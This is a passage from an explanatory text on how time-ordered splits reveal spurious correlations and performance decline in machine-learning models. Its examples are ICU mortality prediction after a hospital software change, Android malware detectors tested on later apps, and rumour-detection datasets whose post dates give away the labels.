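The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUC in the flight-delay study. Here it measures how well the model's ranking separates patients who died from patients who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

With raw codes, performance fell sharply in 2008. The random forest's AUROC for predicting death dropped by 0.29 from 2003 to its worst later year, even when it was retrained on all earlier data. With clinical concepts, the drop was 0.06. These two figures, which people usually quote, each compare one time-ordered score with another, so neither is a score gap. In the table below, "later years" is the average over all test years with yearly retraining, and "largest fall" is the drop from 2003 to the worst year after it.

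| Model | Raw codes: random split | Raw codes: later years | Raw codes: largest fall | Concepts: random split | Concepts: later years | Concepts: largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

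Before rounding, the random forest's score gap was 0.054 with raw codes and 0.017 with concepts. The 0.054 figure understates the loss after the software change because it is an average over ten test years, and the hospital was still using the old software in five of them. A developer would have missed the collapse by testing only on 2006, and would have seen little besides the collapse by testing only on the year of the change.

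The random split did not reveal the problem for a different reason. After shuffling, the training set contained patients from both systems, so the forest could learn one set of rules for the old codes and another for the new ones. It could tell the systems apart by their codes, just as the digit classifier could tell the years apart by a faint background tint.

Blank readings probably made matters worse. Before 2008, a blank under a given code could be a sign that the patient seemed well, because staff tend to order fewer tests for such patients. After the change, a blank under an old code reflected only the new software. Yearly retraining was slow to help most of the models, because the new codes at first made up a small part of the accumulated training data. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new data.

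### Replacing the suspect features

Nestor and colleagues suspected that the software-specific codes had lowered the later scores. They could test this by replacing those codes with features that meant the same thing in both systems and measuring again. The later scores should recover if the codes were the cause, but should change little if the patients themselves had changed.

The later scores recovered, and most of the other usual causes of a gap are easy to rule out for the collapse in 2008. No patient appeared in both training and test data, because the researchers kept only first stays. A change in how common death was would not by itself alter the AUROC, which always compares one patient who died with one who survived. The model also had enough training data, since the scores with clinical concepts were steady from the first test year to the last while the training set grew tenfold.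 Chance variation is too small to explain the collapse. There were about 1,600 deaths in twelve years, or about 135 a year, and a rough calculation suggests that a yearly AUROC based on that many deaths would vary by about 0.02.

Combining the codes removed traces of the software, but it also reduced the number of features and cut the share of missing readings from more than 90% to 78%. That helps under any split, and logistic regression's random-split score rose from 0.71 to 0.85. So the later scores might have improved simply because the data were tidier.

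The compressed version of the data is a good control because it had the same number of features as the clinical concepts and no blanks, but was still made from the old codes. Under the random split, it raised logistic regression from 0.71 to 0.79 and the LSTM from 0.70 to 0.75. Under the time-ordered splits, it did consistently worse than the raw codes. Tidier data were therefore not enough, and a developer relying on the random split would have picked a version that did worse on later data. Automatic grouping by written description came in between, helping logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the random forest or the LSTM.

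This is unusually strong evidence that a model relied on a relation specific to its training period. The year of the change is documented, as is its mechanism, down to the individual code numbers. Removing the mechanism eliminated most of the loss, while a replacement that left it in place did not.

The model had learned a real relation, but in a form that only worked with one piece of software. A fast heart rate or low blood pressure bears on whether a patient survives, and that relation held up well after 2008. This is a milder fault than using pasture to recognise a cow, where the clue never had anything to do with the animal. It was also much easier to repair, because matching the new codes with the old takes clinical expertise but doesn't require waiting for enough patients to die under the new system.

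The match requires the new codes. The experts drew up their 68 concepts using codes from both systems, which a developer in 2007 could not have done. But she could have grouped the old codes by meaning and added the new ones on the day the software changed.

### What the replacement did not explain

With clinical concepts, the LSTM's score still fell by 0.13 between 2003 and its worst year. Its average score gap grew from about 0.02 to about 0.07, because grouping improved its random-split score more than its later scores. The replacement shrank the largest fall for all four models, but it did not shrink the average gap for every model.

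For predictions of long stays, the random forest's largest fall shrank from 0.10 to 0.03, but its average gap was about 0.03 with either version of the data. Something other than the codes must account for that remaining gap. Changes in the patients or their treatment are obvious candidates, but the experiment does not separate the two. Staff also changed their recording habits without any new software. In 2004 they began to log one measure of blood pressure much more often, under the same code as before.

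*Rethinking clinical prediction* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, reports a further sign that performance declines gradually. A random forest trained on clinical concepts from 1,982 patients in 2001 and 2002 had an AUROC of only 0.744 for patients in 2012. The small training set is probably not the main reason, because models trained on about as many patients did well on patients from 2003. Grouping codes into clinical concepts protects a model against a change of software, but it doesn't prevent performance from declining over a decade.

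The same version includes a test with one feature at a time. The Glasgow coma scale, a bedside score of how responsive a patient is, predicted death on its own with an AUROC above 0.77 for as long as its code was in use. Nestor and colleagues took this as a sign that predicting death in intensive care may be too easy a task. If one bedside score predicts death this well, a model needs fragile clues less, and models for harder predictions might lose accuracy faster. The results also come from a single hospital, and different software would need its own set of concepts.

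### Later studies of clinical models

Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) describe MIMIC-III's successor in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*. They still shift each patient's dates, but they include the three-year period in which the care took place so that researchers can study changes in medical practice.

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) examined a different change of codes, the move by US hospitals in the mid-2010s from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases. The number of codes rose from about 13,000 to about 68,000. The researchers trained a separate model on each year's records from 2008 to 2019 to predict deaths in hospital, then tested each model on every year. Models did best on patients from their own side of the change, even though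 the researchers had first mapped both editions onto common chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system.

Replacing the suspect features did not remove the effect here, probably because the chapters did not mean the same thing in both editions. Some common chapters shrank after the change while others grew, as if the new edition had sent similar cases to different chapters. Heart rate means the same thing in any software, but what a disease category covers depends partly on who defines it. The dates are also uncertain by about a year, which may have made the break look sharper than it was, although the main findings held with the three-year periods instead.

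Neither kind of split would reveal a separate problem with using these codes to predict death in hospital. Johnson and colleagues explain that trained staff assign the codes for billing, after reviewing the signed notes on a patient's stay. A model that uses them therefore has information that a doctor at the bedside would not yet have.

*dashi* (2026), a paper on software for detecting such shifts, describes a similar break in emergency calls in the Valencian Community in Spain. The service changed its protocols and its storage system in 2014, and models trained only on earlier calls had the lowest scores across the timeline. Because the researchers trained the models on cumulative years of data, the earliest models also had the least data, so the change of system may not fully explain their low scores.

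Other studies that tested clinical models on later patients report performance losses ranging from slight to severe. In *From data to decisions*, a study of deaths among burn patients, the best model's AUROC fell from 0.966 in cross-validation to 0.948 on later patients. The share of deaths it correctly predicted fell further, from 78% to 68%, but the later group was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 53% to 80%. *Multimodal Transformer–Based Electrocardiogram Analysis for Cardiovascular Comorbidity Detection* reports that average AUROC fell from 0.845 to 0.715 on the most recent tenth of its heart recordings, though normal recordings were still easy to recognise, with an AUROC of 0.969. The study attributes the loss to a shift between older and newer recordings but did not test what had shifted.

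Such a test is often impossible, because a later group of patients differs in more than its date. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026) forecasts which entries in a clinical assessment will change by the next one. A simple score based on how often each entry had changed in the past had an AUROC of 0.831 under a random split and 0.815 under a time-ordered one. The researchers removed the 38 of 2,694 patients whose records spanned a cut-off date, which prevents one kind of leakage. They caution that the later patients were a very different mix, so the result measures robustness to that mix and not to the passage of time alone.

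### Correct rankings with wrong probabilities

The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. A model can rank them well and still give very inaccurate probabilities, such as a 40% risk for a group in which 20% die. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual frequencies, and in several recent studies it worsened while the ranking remained good.

*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested a finished model on 152 later patients. Its AUROC was 0.88, and neither the features nor the rate of severe thirst differed significantly from those in the original group. Yet the model overestimated the risk on average, and its probabilities were too extreme. A change over time could explain this, but so could overfitting to the training data, and 152 patients are too few to tell which.

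Hong Kong's public hospitals have used the APACHE IV scoring system to monitor intensive care since 2007. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that it overestimated deaths there from 2008 to 2018, and they attribute this to advances in the clinical environment. It still ranked patients well by risk of death, with an AUROC of 0.875 on their own data from 107,653 admissions. The evidence of overestimation begins only a year after the hospitals adopted the system, so the estimates may have been too high from the start.

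Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation, none of them retrained during the study. Calibration drifted in all four, often before any detectable change in how well they ranked patients. Changes in workflow, such as inputs that went missing or arrived late, were more strongly and consistently associated with the decline than changes in the patients were. These are associations in four anonymous systems, but they are consistent with the Boston experiment. They also suggest that a count of missing inputs could serve as an early warning, because a hospital can make it immediately, before learning which patients died. In 2008, the count of blanks under the old codes would have jumped as soon as the hospital switched to the new software.

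### A bias created by the time-ordered split

A time-ordered split can also introduce a difference between training and test data that has nothing to do with change. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) aims to predict, before a clinical trial begins, whether it will have an unusually high rate of dosing errors. The study uses 42,112 trials from a US public registry. Every trial had to be finished and have posted results, because its number of errors would otherwise be unknown.

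The first plan was to sort the trials by start date, train on the earliest 70%, and divide the rest equally between validation and test sets. But data collection ended on 1 September 2025, so a trial that began in January 2015 could have run for ten years and still be in the dataset, while one that began in January 2024 had to finish within about twenty months. The most recent part of the dataset therefore had too many short trials, which also tend to enrol fewer people.

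This would have distorted the test in at least two ways. The model would have been tested on small, quick trials that don't match the trials people actually start. The high-error label would probably also have become rarer, since a trial with few participants has few chances for an error. In the test set the researchers eventually used, about 2% of early-stage trials had the label, compared with nearly 8% of late-stage ones. Someone who saw the score change under the first plan could easily have concluded that dosing errors had changed over the years.

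Hêche and colleagues sorted the trials by completion date instead. A long trial then had the same chance of entering the test set as a short one that ended in the same month, and the distributions of participant numbers in the training, validation and test sets became more alike. They didn't compare the models' scores under the two splits, so the size of the error they avoided is unknown.

Sorting by completion date can let a model predict a trial's risk using trials that had not yet begun when that trial started. For example, a trial that ran from 2012 to 2024 goes into the test set, while one that ran from 2018 to 2019 goes into the training set. If trials are sorted by start date instead, one that began before the cut-off date may have finished long after it, so its label would not have existed when the developer trained the model. A stricter design would train only on trials that had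 finished by the cut-off date, test on those that started after it, and end the test period early enough for nearly all of them to have finished. For trials that last many years, that means leaving out the most recent data.

The same selection can occur wherever labels take time to become available. It matters little in intensive care, because the median stay in MIMIC-III is about two days and almost every patient has left before anyone copies the records. It matters far more for five-year cancer survival, because the most recent patients with a known outcome are disproportionately those who died early.

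## Android malware: detectors tested on later apps

Unlike the Boston hospital, people who write malware (software that steals data or does other harm) have a reason to change their software to defeat a model, because a program that resembles last year's is easy to catch. Honest developers also change their apps as Android, Google's operating system for phones, gains new functions. A detector trained on past apps will therefore probably do worse on later ones. It is harder to establish how much of the decline comes from spurious relations and how much from kinds of malware that appeared after training.

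### The apps and the two detectors

*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of dividing 259,230 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2018. The apps come from AndroZoo, a public archive of apps from Google Play and other markets. The researchers labelled them using VirusTotal, which runs a file through many antivirus programs. They called an app harmless if no program flagged it and malicious if at least four did, and they left out apps flagged by one to three.

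About 10% of the apps were malicious, close to the average of several estimates of malware's share of Android apps. The share stayed between 8% and 12% each month, so changes in it can explain little of any gap in scores.

The first detector, Drebin, reads an app's files without running the app, lists yes-or-no features such as the permissions the app requests and the functions it calls, and adds up the features' weights. The second, DeepDrebin, feeds the same features to a neural network. Kan and colleagues kept 10,000 of the more than two million features, choosing those with the largest weights in a model trained on 2014 data.

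The results are F1 scores. Precision is the share of flagged apps that are malicious, recall is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 give an F1 of 0.53. Accuracy would be a poor measure because a detector that never flagged anything would be right on 90% of the apps.

With 10% malware in both the training and test data, the F1 scores were:

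| Training and test data | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold cross-validation over all five years | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test apps from before and after the training period | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 to 2018 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |

The score gap is 0.38 for Drebin and 0.48 for DeepDrebin. Part of it could come from the amount of training data, because each round of cross-validation trains on nine-tenths of five years of apps, while the time-ordered split trains on 2014 alone. But that difference can't explain why the same trained detector does worse as the test apps get newer. Drebin's F1 averaged about 0.75 in the first three months of 2015 and 0.31 in the first three months of 2017.

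Another part of the gap comes from malware families, which are groups of closely related programs. In cross-validation, the training set probably contains at least one member of every family, and Kan and colleagues point out that a single variant may be enough for a detector to recognise many others. This counts as leakage, and makes the random-split score too high, only to the extent that next year's malware comes from new families. If it consists of new variants of known families, a detector in use will also have trained on other members of those families.

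### Harmless and malicious apps from different periods

The last row of the table simulates a common accident in building datasets. Researchers often get their harmless apps from one source and their malicious apps from another, and the two sources may cover different years. If the malicious apps are older, none of them can use a programming interface (a set of functions that Android offers to apps) introduced later, so any app in the dataset that uses it is harmless. A model can then score well by learning to tell old apps from new ones. The dates of social-media posts can reveal their labels in much the same way.

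Taking malware and benign apps from different periods inflated Drebin's score in an earlier, smaller version of the study, as one would expect. That version, *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Drebin's F1 was 0.77 with mismatched periods and 0.58 under a proper time-ordered split. In the extended version the effect on Drebin is reversed, with 0.30 for mismatched periods and 0.47 for the proper split, while DeepDrebin's scores hardly differ.

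The same fault could raise or lower a score. In an invented example, the training data contain malicious apps from 2014 and harmless apps from 2016, and a new interface appeared in 2015. The rule "apps without the new interface are malicious" separates the two classes perfectly. If the test data contain malicious apps from early 2015, before the interface spread, and harmless apps from 2017, the rule still works and the score is far too high. If the malicious test apps also come from 2017, many of them use the new interface, so the rule labels them harmless and the score falls. In both tests, the test apps in each class are later than the training apps in that class. So neither a high score nor a low one rules out this fault.

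An app's market can have the same effect as its date. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, separated Google Play apps from those in all other markets. With a random split and both classes from Google Play, Drebin's F1 was 0.776, and with both classes from the other markets it was 0.658. When one class came from Google Play and the other from elsewhere, in both the training and test data, F1 rose to 0.899. The researchers then swapped the markets in the test set only, and F1 fell to 0.082.

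This demonstrates a spurious relation as clearly as the reversed colours in the digit experiments do. It required a record of where each app came from, but not dates. A random split alone would have produced the 0.899 with no sign of the spurious relation.

Real datasets have this fault to some degree. Chow and colleagues report that about 95% of the harmless apps in the TESSERACT collection were available on Google Play, compared with about 49% of the malicious ones. In APIGraph, another widely used collection, the harmless apps come from Google Play and most of the malicious ones from VirusShare, a malware archive. Five detectors consistently scored higher on APIGraph than on the TESSERACT apps from the same years. The markets may be one reason, but the two collections also use different dates and different thresholds for calling an app malicious.

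### Three constraints on a fair test

Kan and colleagues set out three constraints for testing a malware detector:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, the harmless and malicious apps must come from the same window of time. (The same should hold for the training data, or the model may learn to tell periods apart.)
3. The share of malware in the test data must match the share in the real world, which they estimate at about 10% for Android in these years.

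The third constraint concerns F1 more than time. The F1 of a detector that catches 80% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones depends on the share of malicious apps in the test set. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, the detector makes 80 correct flags and 45 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.71. If 900 are malicious, the same detector makes 720 correct flags and 5 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.89.

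Too much malware in the test data can hide a large gap between cross-validation scores and scores on later apps. With a realistic share of malware, Pendlebury and colleagues found that Drebin's F1 fell from 0.91 in cross-validation to 0.58 on later apps. With 90% malware in both training and test data, it fell only from 0.98 to 0.94, but a program that flagged every app as malware would score 0.95 on that test data.

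The first constraint requires trustworthy dates. TESSERACT orders its apps by the date stored with each app's code. Chow and colleagues warn that attackers can easily alter this date, and that Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. The date is also misleading when old malware reappears. An app written in 2014 and republished in 2017 keeps its old date, so a split by that date can put it in the training set even though it was still reaching phones in 2017.

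Chow and colleagues drew new samples of apps dated 2014 to 2018, some from AndroZoo as it stood in 2019 and some from AndroZoo as it stood in 2025. In the 2025 samples, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in 2014. The mix of malware for the same five years therefore depended on when the samples were collected. Chow and colleagues recommend dating each app by when it was uploaded to its market, and found that the date of its first submission to VirusTotal was a poor substitute.

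### A score for performance over time

A single F1 for four years of test data conceals when the detector failed. Kan and colleagues therefore compute F1 for each month and summarise the resulting curve as the area under time, or AUT:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [P(k) + P(k+1)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

N is the number of test months and P(k) is the score in month k. If F1 is 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 in four successive months, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the AUT is their mean, 1.7/3, or 0.57. The ordinary average of the four scores is 0.55, which differs because the first and last months count half as much as the others in AUT. A detector that made no mistakes in any month would have an AUT of 1.

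Over all 48 test months, Drebin has an AUT of 0.50 and DeepDrebin 0.49. On the single F1 in the earlier table Drebin was well ahead, but AUT weights every month equally, however many apps it contains. Computing AUT for each year separately gives a more useful picture:

| Detector | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

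DeepDrebin is ahead in 2016 and behind in the other three years. The 2018 version of the study, whose test data ended in 2016, had suggested that deep learning held up better than older methods. Kan and colleagues withdrew that conclusion after adding two more years of test data.

The scores didn't decline steadily. Drebin's AUT was 0.55 for July to September 2018 and 0.14 for the last three months of that year. The training year also matters. When Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on one year's apps at a time and tested it on the next year's, its AUT ranged from 0.63 to 0.80.

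### New families and fading features

Kan and colleagues describe a detector that learns the features that identify whichever malware families are common in its training period, instead of the broader characteristics of malware. They treat this as a spurious correlation, which is reasonable if the detector is meant to recognise malicious behaviour in general. But if a company wants a detector for known families and plans to update it every month, the detector should learn those features.

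In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) traced which apps caused the decline in the 2014–2018 collection. They trained a detector similar to Drebin on the first six months. To simplify the analysis, they kept only the five largest malware families, after checking that the decline looked much the same without the others.

The researchers split each later month's apps into two halves. They tested on one half and added the other to the original training data to train a second detector. In any month where the second detector did much better than the original, the new apps must have contained something that the original training data lacked. The researchers also trained a third detector, adding only the malicious apps from the extra half.

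The second and third detectors did about equally well, so information about newer harmless apps helped little. The difference between the first two detectors grew most sharply in three particular months, when the malware that only the second detector caught belonged to two families, Airpush and Dnotua. Adding examples of Dnotua from a later six-month period to the original training data improved detection considerably. Chow and colleagues conclude that the rise of these two families explains most of the fall in performance.

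This is good evidence that malware families matter, but more of them probably matter than it suggests. With only five families left in the data, one or two were likely to dominate. The second detector was also trained on apps from the same month as its test apps, so near-copies of test apps in its training data may have made its advantage larger than any real update would achieve.

The evidence is mixed on whether harmless apps also change over time. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) reports that false alarms rose over time and concludes that harmless apps do change. In the TESSERACT data, Drebin's precision held steady for two years and then dropped. Recall fell earlier, so the main problem during those two years was missed malware.

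New malware families and changes in the features of old families both lower recall, but they are different problems. Both occur in the data used in *TIF* (2025). The Dowgin family, common in the training period, gradually disappears and a family named Artemis emerges. Airpush is present throughout, but its features shift as Android's interfaces change. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) separates the two problems for Windows malware by following one family at a time. It also cites earlier work by Singh and colleagues that found no significant change within the few families they examined.

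Researchers can also trace the decline to features instead of families. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022) reports that roughly 100 features caused most of the decline of a Drebin-type detector. One was the use of DES, an old encryption method that some malware used to hide parts of its code. Malware used DES less over time, perhaps because it made the programs easier to spot. Unlike the interface that merely revealed an app's age, DES served a purpose in malware, which has a real reason to hide code. But attackers could hide code with another method, so the association didn't last.

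These two accounts of the decline are compatible. A hundred fading features may largely be the marks of a few fading malware families, so the losses attributed to each can't be added together. None of these analyses measures what share of the decline comes from spurious relations rather than new malware, and that share would depend on the definition of "spurious". The experiment with swapped markets gives the clearest example of a spurious relation, because a detector shouldn't use an app's market to judge what the app does.

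### Twelve years of apps

Five years of data may be unrepresentative. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025 (none from 2015), with 1,380 malware families. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, leaving out the final month of each year for a same-period test. They then tested the detectors on a near period, 2016–2017, and a far one, 2018–2025. The results for LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees, were:

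| Test period | F1 | Missed malware | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same period | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.996 |
| Near | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.741 |
| Far | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.780 |

The same-period test holds out whole months rather than a random sample, although Haque and colleagues label it i.i.d. It should therefore contain fewer near-copies of training apps than a shuffled split would. But half of the test apps come from the end of 2013, and the training data include most of 2014, so the detector has still trained on apps later than that half.

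Nearly all the loss came from missed malware, while false alarms became slightly rarer. This agrees with the 2023 finding that newer harmless apps caused few problems. AUROC, which measures only ranking, was slightly better in the far period than in the near one, although F1 was worse. A lower threshold for flagging apps might have recovered some of the lost detections, but with more false alarms.

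F1 varied widely around the averages, with a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points in both later periods. F1 fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, was higher in 2019–2022 than in 2018, and fell again between 2023 and 2024. Haque and colleagues interpret the falls as signs of large changes in the data.

A lower share of malware may have contributed to the fall in F1. The dataset was meant to be half malware each year, well above the real share, but too few malicious apps were found for 2017 and from 2023 onwards, the same years in which F1 fell. Less malware lowers F1 even if the detector is no worse. But this can't explain most of the loss, because the proportion of malware that a detector misses doesn't depend on how much malware there is. With equal classes, a miss rate of 50.5% and a false-alarm rate of 1.9% would still give an F1 of only about 65%.

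Haque and colleagues also measured how much the frequencies of individual features differed between each pair of years. The differences were generally larger for years further apart. This confirms that apps changed, but not that the detectors relied on the features that changed.

They then compared malware from the same family across years. Only ten families appeared in every year up to 2024. For several of them, including Airpush, the similarity between successive years stayed fairly level, which means that the family changed at a steady rate, whether fast or slow. Dnotua's similarity varied much more, especially around 2017 and 2018. Drebin had done badly on the TESSERACT apps in early 2017, and Chow and colleagues had blamed the decline in that collection on Dnotua and one other family.

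A third analysis used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it. The researchers listed the 100 most influential features for each month. Lists from consecutive months shared only about 18 features (a Jaccard distance of about 0.9). The lists for the APIGraph collection changed less. The turnover suggests that the predictions depended on different features at different times, but each list came from only 100 test apps, so some turnover would occur even between two samples from the same month.

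### Checking whether each feature keeps its association

A feature can become more or less common without misleading a detector, as long as it still indicates the same class. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, propose a score that measures this for every feature, without reference to any particular detector:

1. In the training data, compare the feature's values in malicious and harmless apps with a standard statistical test (the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test).
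2. If the difference is statistically significant, record +1 when higher values go with malware and −1 when they go with harmless apps. Otherwise record 0.
3. Do the same with the later batch of apps.
4. Give the feature +1 point if it has the same nonzero direction in both sets, and −1 if the direction reversed or if there is an association in only one set. If there is none in either, give it 0.
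5. Average the points over all features.

Suppose that of ten features, five keep their association, one reverses, two lose theirs, and two never had one. The score is (5 − 1 − 2)/10, or 0.2. A new association also subtracts 1 from the numerator, because a detector trained on the old data couldn't have learned it.

Minnei and colleagues computed the score for several detectors on both Android and Windows programs. Higher scores went with higher F1, with a correlation of 0.579 for Android and 0.721 for Windows. They caution that detectors with similar scores could still have different F1 values, so stability alone does not predict performance. The correlations also combine detectors that were never updated with others retrained on every new batch of data. Because retraining raises both the score and F1, the correlations are a weaker guide to what would happen to a single unchanged detector.

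The score reflects the direction of a feature's relation to the label but not its strength, which would matter for the coloured digits. In that example, colour's agreement with the label fell from 90% to 80% between years 1 and 2. Because the direction stayed the same, colour would receive +1, just like shape. It would lose a point only in year 3, after the relation had reversed and any detector that used it had already failed.

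The number of apps also affects the result. The Android training set had 75,000 apps, while the later batches averaged about 14,000. A weak association could be statistically significant in the training set but not in a later batch, and would then count as lost even if the association itself had not changed.

Despite these limits, the score can help explain why F1 fell, which a score gap alone cannot do. If F1 falls while most associations hold, a developer should look for another cause, such as a new family with an unfamiliar combination of features. If many associations reverse, features the detector relied on have become misleading, and the developer can list them.

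### Measuring attention to irrelevant parts of a file

All these analyses need later data or a second source. Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, instead used expert knowledge of how Windows programs are built. They studied two neural networks, MalConv and BBDNN, that read a program's raw bytes. They think three parts of a Windows program should be irrelevant to whether it is malicious: an old header kept for compatibility with DOS, the unused "slack" bytes that pad its sections, and any bytes appended at the end.

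They used integrated gradients to measure how much each part influenced a prediction. This method starts with an empty file, moves in small steps towards the real one, and adds up how strongly the network's output responds to each byte along the way. They calculated each part's share of the total, using 210 malicious and 210 harmless programs.

| Network and type of program | DOS header | Slack bytes | Program code |
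|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, harmless | 5% | 26% | 54% |
| MalConv, malicious | 7% | 9% | 51% |
| BBDNN, harmless | 2% | 41% | 48% |
| BBDNN, malicious | 3% | 11% | 55% |

The code received the most weight in every row, but for harmless programs BBDNN gave almost as much to padding. This kind of check can find a spurious relation before it stops holding, even one that no split could reveal because it was equally strong throughout the data.

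The percentages are rough. All the harmless programs came from the system folder of one fresh installation of Windows 11, so the large share for slack bytes may reflect how Microsoft builds its own files. Longer sections also tend to have larger shares because they contain more bytes. The bytes at the end of the file had a share of zero, but MalConv reads only the first megabyte and BBDNN the first 100 kilobytes, so in most cases the networks did not receive them.

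A large share also doesn't prove that a network depends on the padding, because it might reach the same answer from the code alone. Nestor and colleagues answered the equivalent question for hospital records by replacing the suspect features and measuring the scores again. For Windows programs, a similar test would overwrite the slack bytes with zeros, retrain the network, and compare its performance on later programs.

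## Rumour detection: posts whose dates give away the label

A malware detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones if its harmless and malicious examples come from different periods. Several standard datasets for detecting rumours on social media have the same fault. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023, *It's about Time*) tried to split them by date and found that in two of them, Twitter 16 and Weibo, the rumours and the other posts don't overlap in time at all. The date of a post in either dataset is therefore enough to work out its label.

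In this research, a rumour is an unconfirmed claim that is worth checking. Some detectors only separate rumours from other posts, while others sort posts into true rumours, false rumours, unverified rumours and non-rumours. Moderators would want a detector mainly for new stories, because finding more copies of a story that fact-checkers have already dealt with is much easier.

### Posts about one event

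When something happens, many people post about it within hours or days, using the same names, places and phrases and often copying each other's posts. A random split puts some of the posts about each event in the training set and others in the test set.

Mu and colleagues give examples of near-identical posts from four datasets. Two tweets in Twitter 15 complain that nobody cares about the driver who died with the actor Paul Walker, and differ in that one says "who died" and the other "that died". Judging by their ID numbers, they were posted about twenty minutes apart. Two posts in Twitter 16 have identical words about Greenland's "kissing islands". In PHEME, a collection of tweets about nine news events, one post begins "happening now in #ferguson" and another "Right now in #ferguson". The paper lists zero character changes between these two, which can't be right. Two posts on Weibo, a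 Chinese platform, warn people to drink from cans through a straw because a woman had died, and differ only in the closing line.

The Ferguson posts consist of a place, a time and a link, so their wording gives almost no indication of whether they are rumours. A classifier trained on the first post can still label the second correctly.

### Scores under random and time-ordered splits

Mu and colleagues reduced each dataset to two labels, which left 742 posts in Twitter 15, 410 in Twitter 16, 5,802 in PHEME and 4,664 in Weibo. Under every split, they trained on 70% of the posts, validated on 10% and tested on 20%, so the amount of training data can't explain the gaps. Their models included logistic regression on words and short phrases, and BERT, a neural network trained on a large body of general text and then further trained on the posts.

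For Twitter 15 and PHEME they made an ordinary time-ordered split. This was impossible for Twitter 16 and Weibo, where the latest posts all have the same label. They therefore sorted the posts with each label separately and put the latest 20% of each into the test set. The F1 scores, averaged over the two labels, were:

| Dataset and model | Random | Time-ordered | Time-ordered within each label |
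|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15, logistic regression | 85.0 | 56.4 | 41.4 |
| Twitter 15, BERT | 87.9 | 52.9 | 52.8 |
| Twitter 16, logistic regression | 89.3 | – | 48.7 |
| Twitter 16, BERT | 91.5 | – | 47.2 |
| PHEME, logistic regression | 80.9 | 63.9 | 63.5 |
| PHEME, BERT | 84.8 | 73.7 | 75.7 |
| Weibo, logistic regression | 90.1 | – | 77.9 |
| Weibo, BERT | 91.2 | – | 87.5 |

BERT's score drops from about 90 to roughly chance level on the two small Twitter datasets, but by less than four points on Weibo.

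Label shift contributes little to BERT's drop in score on Twitter 15. Under the ordinary time-ordered split, rumours make up 55% of the training posts but only 35% of the test posts. Sorting posts by date within each label keeps rumours at about half of both sets, and BERT's score is almost the same.

Sorting within each label has its own drawback, because some test posts may be older than some training posts. Suppose all the rumours in a dataset date from January to June and all the other posts from July to December. The test set then contains the June rumours, while the training set contains earlier rumours and non-rumours from July onwards. A June rumour may share more topics with the July posts than with the January ones, so a classifier that relies on topical words will tend to label it a non-rumour. The score can fall below chance, even though a simple rule based on the date would label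 every post correctly.

### How much near-copies explain

Mu and colleagues also counted BERT's mistakes and the test posts that were within 20 character changes of a training post. The last column below, calculated from their counts, excludes those near-copies.

| Dataset and split | Test posts | Wrong | Near-copies | Error rate without near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15, time-ordered | 148 | 63 | 3 | 42% |
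| Twitter 15, random | 149 | 12 | 35 | 11% |
| PHEME, time-ordered | 1,161 | 301 | 39 | 26% |
| PHEME, random | 1,161 | 150 | 181 | 14% |

BERT correctly classified all 35 near-copies in the random Twitter 15 test set. Leaving them out raises its error rate from 8% to 11%, still far below the 42% under the time-ordered split. The near-copies in the test set therefore directly account for about three points of the nearly 35-point gap between the two splits. On PHEME, they account for less than one point of a 13-point gap.

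Most of the gap must have another source, which could still be the shared events. Two people can tell the same story in quite different words, and a limit of 20 character changes would miss that.

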